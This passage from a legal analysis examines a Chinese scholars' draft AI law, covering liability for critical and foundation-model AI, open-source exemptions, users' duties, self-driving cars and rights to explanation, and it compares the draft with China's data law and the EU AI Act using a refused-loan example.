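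Delay matters most for large foundation models, since many other products may depend on one within weeks. A few days before Zhang's group published its draft, 24 Chinese and Western experts proposed another solution in Beijing. According to AI Safety in China, they called for countries to register training runs above certain thresholds. Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance signed, though this did not commit their companies to anything. With registration at that stage, the state would know about a large model before its release, and the developer would not have to wait for permission. The scholars' draft could add this registration requirement to Article 53 and keep designation for everything else.

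### Who pays for damage

Article 85 sets two rules for compensation. A provider whose ordinary AI causes damage must pay compensation if the provider has failed to perform its duties under the law. In the loan example, the applicant would normally have to show what the vendor did wrong, which would be difficult because the vendor does not have to publish its risk assessment. The article does not expressly require that the failure caused the damage. Read literally, it could make a vendor that forgot to list its contact details liable for an unrelated error, but a court would probably require a connection between the failure and the damage.

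Article 85 presumes that the provider of critical AI is at fault, so the provider must pay compensation unless it proves otherwise. If another law caps compensation, the cap applies unless the developer or provider acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The presumption applies only to providers, although Wang and colleagues describe it as one against developers. A company that develops critical AI for somebody else to provide would therefore not have to prove that it was not at fault.

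Zheng (2024), one of the seven drafters, has argued for stricter liability. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* ("Identifying the Liable Parties and Designing Liability for AI Applications") proposed liability without fault for high-risk AI, presumed fault for limited-risk AI and ordinary fault for low-risk AI. Zheng's high-risk category would therefore carry heavier liability than critical AI does under Article 85. Zheng argued that injured people would receive full compensation, society would distribute the technology's risks fairly, and the liability system would not contradict itself.

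The two rules lead to different results when a careful company's system still causes harm. Suppose a diagnostic system misses a tumour although its provider tested it thoroughly and disclosed its error rate. Under Article 85, the provider could prove that it was not at fault, and the patient might receive nothing from the provider. Under liability without fault, the provider would have to compensate the patient anyway. Such cases may be common because even a well-made system gets some answers wrong.

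Article 88 helps some of these people by preserving their claims against the producer and seller of a defective AI product. China's Civil Code generally makes a producer liable for defects without proof of fault. The patient might therefore have a stronger claim over a faulty surgical robot than over an online diagnostic service, even if the mistake were the same. Zheng may have wanted to avoid this sort of contradiction.

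Strict liability would raise the cost of supplying useful systems, and some companies might withdraw them. Zheng still has the better argument for medicine and infrastructure, because patients seldom choose the software that doctors use on them, and a provider can insure against errors and spread the cost among its customers. The argument is weaker for a foundation model, whose maker often does not know how others will use it.

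Article 89 adds punitive damages in serious cases if the person responsible knew of a significant safety risk and did not take the necessary measures. The yearly assessment could be evidence of what a provider knew, so the provider has a strong reason to fix the problems it finds, but also a reason to describe them vaguely.

### Products built on a foundation model

Article 90 places the main liability on those who use a foundation model to develop, provide or use another AI product. The model's provider shares liability only if it knew, or should have known, that they were using the model for illegal activities, and caused damage by failing to take the necessary measures. Liability is then joint and several, so the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

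In the essays by 杨 and colleagues, Cheng complained that lawmakers tend to put responsibility on service providers, who often have little control over the technology. Cheng recommended dividing responsibility clearly between the makers of foundation models and those who build on them. Article 90 divides responsibility but only partly addresses the complaint. If the scoring system discriminates because of bias in the foundation model, the vendor is held responsible first, although it never saw the model's training data. The model company could say that it knew of no illegal activity.

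The applicant might still try to sue the model company under Article 85, if the state has identified its model as critical AI. The company would then have to prove that it was not at fault. The draft does not explain how Article 85 relates to Article 90. A court could treat Article 90 as the more specific rule, and the presumption of fault would then seldom help people harmed by a foundation model inside another company's product.

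Article 90 also requires the foundation model's developer to sign an agreement or standard contract with whoever develops, provides or uses the derived AI. The contract must specify the scope of authorisation, restrictions on use, the handling of risks and legal liability. The vendor could use the contract to obtain the test results it needs for its own risk assessment. A large model company would probably write the standard terms and pass as much liability as possible to the vendor, and the article does not prevent this. Such terms would determine which of the two companies pays but should not defeat the applicant's claim.

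### Open-source models

Article 90's rule on shared liability has an exception for open-source models, even though Article 95 already excludes free and open-source AI from the law. Perhaps the Article 90 exception is for open-source models that are not free. A company that charged for such a model would then have all the duties in the draft but would not share liability for what its customers did. Han's essay suggests a simpler explanation, that the drafters saw the exemption from liability as a natural consequence of the exclusion and wrote both into the draft, which would make the Article 90 exception redundant.

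The exclusion could reach well beyond small community projects. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek intends to remain open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the numbers its models learned in training. If these releases count as free and open-source AI, DeepSeek would be exempt from the draft's duties for large foundation models, which include carrying out yearly assessments, keeping an emergency plan and using value alignment.

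The draft does not define "free" or "open-source", so it is unclear whether open-weight models count. Article 19 encourages companies to publish source code, hardware designs and application services, but does not mention weights. Under a strict definition, a model would not be open source if its developer released the weights but kept the training data and code secret.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act offers a more practical test. The licence must allow people to access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the developer must publish its parameters. A model with a permissive licence would qualify even if its training data remained secret. A model whose licence banned commercial use or required large companies to pay probably would not. Two equally capable Chinese models could therefore differ in whether they qualify.

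The European exemption is also much narrower than Article 95. It frees open-source developers from certain documentation duties but still requires a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content, and it does not apply to models with systemic risk. The Model AI Law falls between the two. In Zhou's account of version 2.0, providers of free, open-source AI may have their liability reduced or removed under certain conditions.

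Supporters of a broad exemption can cite the open-source and research exemptions already in China's rules. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reported that researchers led by Tongji University, writing in *Science*, found the Chinese system notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while keeping safety risks under control. This finding supports leniency towards those who publish a model, but it does not show that the same company needs an exemption when it runs the model as a service for the public.

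Read literally, Article 95 could exempt a free chatbot that runs on an open-source model from the entire law, even if a large company operates it. Han's argument that people who release a model cannot control its later use does not justify this exemption, because a company can monitor, restrict or switch off a chatbot it runs itself. The draft could exempt the release of a model and still apply to services that use it.

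Even this narrower exemption would leave a problem with the largest models, because a developer that has published the weights can't recall every copy. An assessment after release therefore comes too late to prevent misuse. Han's point about lack of control is a good reason not to blame developers for everything users later do, but it is also a reason to test the strongest models before release. The EU's approach of ending the exemption for models that pose systemic risk would fit the scholars' draft well, if officials first set a level for foundation models under Article 50.

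Companies that adapt open models are in a different position, and a Chinese court has already considered a case involving one. Just Security, an American law and policy site, reported that the court expected the defendant to have a sufficient understanding of what its system generated in specific applications and to bear a corresponding duty of care. The site concluded that modifying a model and using it commercially can turn a neutral technology provider into an active contributor to infringement. Article 90 similarly makes those who build on a foundation model responsible for the result.

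## What must users do, and what may people affected by AI demand?

The scholars' draft has a chapter on the duties of developers and providers but none on the duties of users. Apart from the general principles, users' duties appear in separate articles on copyright, employment, purchasing and particular industries.

| Article | Users concerned | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | All | Obey the law and professional ethics, protect the security of AI, and do no harm to others' rights |
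| 36 | People claiming copyright or a patent | Disclose whether AI mainly generated the content |
| 37 | Employers | Tell workers about AI; do not punish or dismiss them by AI alone |
| 51 | Users of critical AI | Give priority to secure and trustworthy equipment and services when buying |
| 69, 70 | State bodies and courts | Treat AI decisions only as a reference |
| 71 | Online news services | Set up a system to review and approve news, keep it accurate, and use more visible labels |
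| 72 | Medical services | Hold the required licences; treat AI decisions only as a reference |
| 73 | People using social media bots | Do not manipulate opinion about products or businesses |
| 74 | Anyone processing biometric data with AI | Have a specific purpose and sufficient need; prefer other methods that work as well |
| 75 | Users of self-driving cars | Learn the self-driving functions; follow traffic rules and the manual |

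Users must also leave the identifiers on AI-generated content in place.

Article 36 allows copyright or patent protection for AI-generated content that meets the ordinary legal conditions, depending on how much the user contributed to the final result. A user who applies for protection must disclose, without being asked, whether AI mainly generated the content. Disclosing that AI did much of the work weakens the claim, so the user has a reason to understate AI's share. The article does not define "mainly" or specify who must receive the disclosure. If the user and the provider have no clear agreement on ownership, the rights go to the user, but a provider could claim them in its terms of service.

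The ban in Article 73 only protects consumers from fake opinion about goods and businesses, so a political campaign using bots would be illegal only if it broke another rule. Providers must control how much the bots publish, review the content and restrict users who abuse the bots.

Under Article 74, an office that can admit its staff with a card should prefer the card to face recognition. In the essays by 杨 and colleagues, Yang Jianjun recommended two firmer limits that the draft does not contain. He would ban certain evaluations of people based on their faces or fingerprints, and ban emotion detection at work and in education.

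### Employers, officials, courts and doctors

Article 37 requires employers to explain the scope, basic functions and legal basis of their AI when they sign a labour contract. Because this duty applies at signing, an employer that installs a monitoring system a year later might not have to tell its existing staff, and a delivery rider without a labour contract might never receive the information. The article also bars employers from using AI to impose illegal overtime or intrude on workers' privacy.

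The rules for officials, courts and doctors are stricter than the rule for employers. An employer may not dismiss someone "based solely on AI", which leaves open how much a manager must contribute to the decision. Under Articles 69, 70 and 72, an AI decision can only be a reference, even if nobody objects to it. However, a judge could copy a recommended sentence after only a glance. Requiring judges, officials and doctors to record independent reasons would be a simple way to discourage this, but none of these articles does so.

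### Self-driving cars

Zheng Zhifeng explained in the essays that the chapter on special uses addresses typical problems in nine fields and leaves the details to later laws. Lawmakers are now filling in those details for self-driving cars. Xinhua's *China enhances legal framework for autonomous vehicles in draft road safety law* (2026) reports that the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress began its first reading of a revised Road Traffic Safety Law on 25 August 2026. Yangtse Evening Post's *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布* (2026) reports that the text went out for 30 days of public comment on 28 August.

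The revision distinguishes cars that perform the whole driving task under certain conditions from cars that only assist a driver. China Daily's *China proposes new safety rules for autonomous vehicles and electric bicycles* (2026) reports that the ordinary rules would apply to cars with only driver assistance and to self-driving cars with that function switched off. If a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself, its manufacturer or importer would be responsible for the violation. Beijing News's *道路交通安全法拟修订* (2026) adds that a company that blames something other than the self-driving function must prove that claim, and that nobody may alter the function without authorisation.

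Article 75 of the scholars' draft does not distinguish between drivers who use assistance and users of self-driving cars. Zheng told China Youth Daily (*为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, 2026) that a driver with assistance must still hold the wheel, watch the road and be ready to take over, whereas the user of a self-driving car has no driving task while the system is running. Zheng thought it inappropriate to hold that user responsible as a driver. Article 75 refers users to the instruction manual, so a manufacturer could widen its customers' duties by writing a more demanding manual.

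The hardest case is the handover between car and driver. Zheng Fei, a legal scholar at CUPL who advised the government on the revision, said in Sixth Tone's *China Moves to Address Self-Driving Cars in National Law* (2026) that liability during the handover remains unresolved, and that the revision does not fully address compensation, product liability or criminal liability. Zheng also warned that manufacturers could deactivate the system or tamper with it to avoid liability. Article 75 of the scholars' draft would not settle these questions either, but it forbids developers and providers to treat other road users differently without reasonable grounds when the car is in danger. This presumably covers programming a car to protect some people at others' expense.

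### Liability for users' mistakes

Under Article 86, a user who is at fault must pay for damage caused by using AI. A developer or provider that neglected its own duties bears "corresponding" liability. Other laws take precedence where they differ. Article 86 names developers as well as providers, unlike the main rule on providers' liability, so the applicant in the loan example might have a claim under it against the model company.

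To win, the applicant would probably have to prove that the bank was at fault. If the vendor had warned that its system performed poorly for people with short credit histories, and the bank applied the same cut-off score to them anyway, that would be good evidence of fault. Without a warning, fault would be harder to prove, because the draft contains few specific duties that a court could use to judge the bank's conduct.

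Liu Chengwei and Ma Ruicong (2025) offer a more detailed standard in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源* ("The Normative Sources of the Duty of Care for Users of Generative Artificial Intelligence"). They argue that a defined duty of care lets a court compare a user's behaviour with what others would reasonably do, without having to establish the user's state of mind. They draw on a German doctrine under which people must protect others from dangers they are well placed to control. In one of the old cases behind it, a vet had an anthrax-infected cow slaughtered and failed to protect a butcher with a wounded hand.

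Liu and Ma grade the duties by use and by the user's abilities:

- All users should label deepfakes and AI-generated content they upload to online platforms, and check output for obviously illegal, discriminatory or false material that they could reasonably foresee.
- Businesses and others who process personal information should also disclose their use of AI, and explain it when it significantly affects someone.
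- Professional users in high-risk settings should assign trained staff to supervise the system, use relevant and representative data, and keep logs for at least six months. If they discover a risk, they should stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities.

The last group of duties would fill a gap in the scholars' draft. A bank with these duties would have to stop using the scoring system and report the problem if a faulty update made it refuse every applicant from one city. Liu and Ma wrote about generative AI, but their reasoning applies equally well to scoring systems. Their scheme is harder to apply to a small landlord who screens tenants with AI, because the landlord has little technical ability but could cause serious harm.

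They also object to the Model AI Law's exemption for all personal use, because ordinary people's misuse of deepfake tools causes much of the harm. The scholars' draft has a similar exclusion for personal and family affairs. Someone who publishes a fake video of a neighbour has arguably gone beyond personal affairs, but the draft does not define where personal affairs end.

### Notices about infringement

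Article 87 lets victims act against a user through the provider. For example, a singer whose voice a user has cloned can send the provider a notice with the singer's real identity and initial evidence of the infringement, and ask it to block certain prompts or close the user's account. The provider must promptly forward the notice to the user and warn of the risk. If the provider does not take the necessary measures in time, it is liable together with the user for the additional damage. If it knew or should have known about the infringement and did nothing, it shares liability even without a notice.

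Cheng Ying had recommended such a "notice and delete" system in the essays. It is quicker than a lawsuit, but it cannot remove a song that the user has already posted elsewhere. It also omits a protection in China's Civil Code, which lets an internet user answer an infringement notice with evidence that they did not infringe. Article 87 gives the provider a reason to close an account whenever the provider is in doubt.

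### The rights in Article 35

Article 35 gives different rights to two groups of people. One group, users, may refuse AI or stop using it unless it is part of the product's "basic functions". A user could probably turn off an AI shopping assistant but not demand a chatbot without AI. In less clear cases, the provider has considerable control because it can design the product to make AI a basic function.

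The other rights belong to anyone whom AI may significantly affect, user or not. Such a person may:

- ask the AI provider for an explanation
- reject a decision made solely by AI
- ask the provider to make the decision again with human participation

People may demand an explanation even if AI did not make the decision alone. They may probably demand a new decision only if AI made the original one alone, because this right appears to refer back to the decisions that a person may reject. The article does not require the human reviewer to have particular expertise or authority, and the new decision may be the same as the old one.

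### The refused loan

The applicant has a strong claim to an explanation, since being refused a loan can significantly affect someone's interests. But the bank may be only a user, so the result depends on how it makes its decisions.

| How the bank decides | What the applicant can probably demand |
|---|---|
| Its app refuses the loan within seconds | All three rights against the bank, if the bank counts as a provider |
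| A clerk formally approves whatever the system recommends | An explanation from the vendor; rejection and a new decision only if a court disregards the clerk's approval |
| A loan officer weighs the score with other evidence | An explanation from the vendor |

The vendor can explain how the system produced the score, but it may not know the bank's cut-off or other reasons for its decision. The vendor could also have a person check the data and recalculate the score, but only the bank can reconsider the loan.

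Article 35 names the provider for explanations and new decisions, but not for the right to reject a decision, so the applicant could arguably assert that right against a bank that is only a user. Rejecting a refusal would achieve little on its own, because the applicant would still have no loan.

The draft does not define "solely". If any human involvement were enough, a bank could avoid the right by having a clerk approve several hundred decisions a day without reviewing them. A better test would be whether the clerk had the information, time and authority to disagree, and sometimes did. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, holding that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. On that reasoning, the clerk's approval would not exempt the bank's process, and the vendor's score would count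 as a decision too.

### Chinese data law and the EU AI Act

The applicant already has a more direct claim under Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law, in force since November 2021. When an automated decision significantly affects someone, they can ask whoever processes their personal information to explain it, and they can refuse a decision made solely by automated means. The bank processes the applicant's information for its own purposes, so it must respond even if another company built the system. Liu and Ma likewise treat a business that analyses its customers' information with AI as both a user of AI and a processor of personal information.

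Liu and Ma think an ordinary person should be able to understand the explanation. They reject demands for complete source code, which would expose trade secrets and be useless to most people. For the applicant, it would be useful to learn that a short credit history lowered the score most, and by how much.

The draft would add an express right to a new decision with human participation, which Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lacks. It would also protect organisations, so a small company could challenge a refused loan, and it would cover AI decisions that involve no personal information. Both the bank and the AI vendor would have to explain the decision. But the draft would not solve the problem of a clerk who simply approves the AI's decision, because it uses the word "solely", as Article 24 does.

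Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, the applicant would face neither difficulty in seeking an explanation. The applicant would ask the bank, because requests go to the deployer, the Act's term for an organisation that uses AI in its work. The article covers decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a person made the final decision. AI that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk under the Act, as Leaseurope, a leasing industry association, notes. The deployer must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision, but the article gives no right to a new decision.

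It is less clear when Europeans can use this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment then postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a guide from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. *Digital Omnibus AI*, by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, describes the postponed requirements as Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so its original date may still stand. But the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk, and an applicant would probably have trouble relying on Article 86 before those rules apply.

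The scholars' draft could combine the best of these rules by having people send requests to whoever makes the decision and requiring the AI provider to help answer them. Someone applying to a bank, for example, would then need to know only the bank's name.

### Equality, privacy and help

The other rights in Chapter III are mostly written as duties on developers and providers. Article 32 requires reasonable measures to avoid discrimination by gender, faith, region, age, ethnicity or economic capacity. Including economic capacity is awkward for credit scoring, because a lender has to consider whether an applicant can repay. It would make more sense as a ban on refusing applicants who can repay because they are poor. The article also refers to the equality of users, and a loan applicant may not count as one, so the applicant might have to rely on the general ban on unreasonable differential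 treatment.

Under Article 34, developers and providers need consent or another legal basis before they use AI to evaluate someone's habits, interests, health, finances or credit. They may not collect unnecessary personal information, and they must handle people's requests to see, correct or delete their data. If a vendor's records wrongly show that an applicant missed a payment, correcting the records could help the applicant more than an explanation of the resulting score.

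Article 38 requires developers and providers to consider the needs of people who find digital services harder to use, including older people and people with disabilities. They must improve AI's ability to detect cybercrime, which should help protect older people from fraud. For minors, they must build special protective functions and avoid content or features that encourage addiction. The article does not specify how providers should determine a user's age, and doing so could require them to collect more personal information. Article 39 adds a requirement for help and training when a product involves people's significant interests.

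### Complaints and lawsuits

Article 40 requires AI providers to set up a convenient way for people to exercise their rights. A provider that rejects a request must give reasons within a reasonable time. If it rejects the request or does not deal with it promptly, the person can sue. The article sets no deadline in days and does not specify what a court may order. A court could probably require an explanation or a new decision, but would be unlikely to order a bank, for example, to make a loan.

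Article 40 allows lawsuits only against providers. If the bank is only a user, the applicant would do better to sue under the Personal Information Protection Law, which already lets people go to court when a processor refuses their requests.

Article 92 allows public prosecutors, consumer organisations and other approved bodies to sue when unlawful provision of AI harms many people. This matters because few people would sue over one refused loan. If a vendor's system discriminated against thousands of applicants, these bodies could sue the vendor. The article covers only the provision of AI, so they could not use it to sue a bank that caused the same harm by using the system. Prosecutors could still sue the bank under the Personal Information Protection Law, but only if it had also mishandled the applicants' data.
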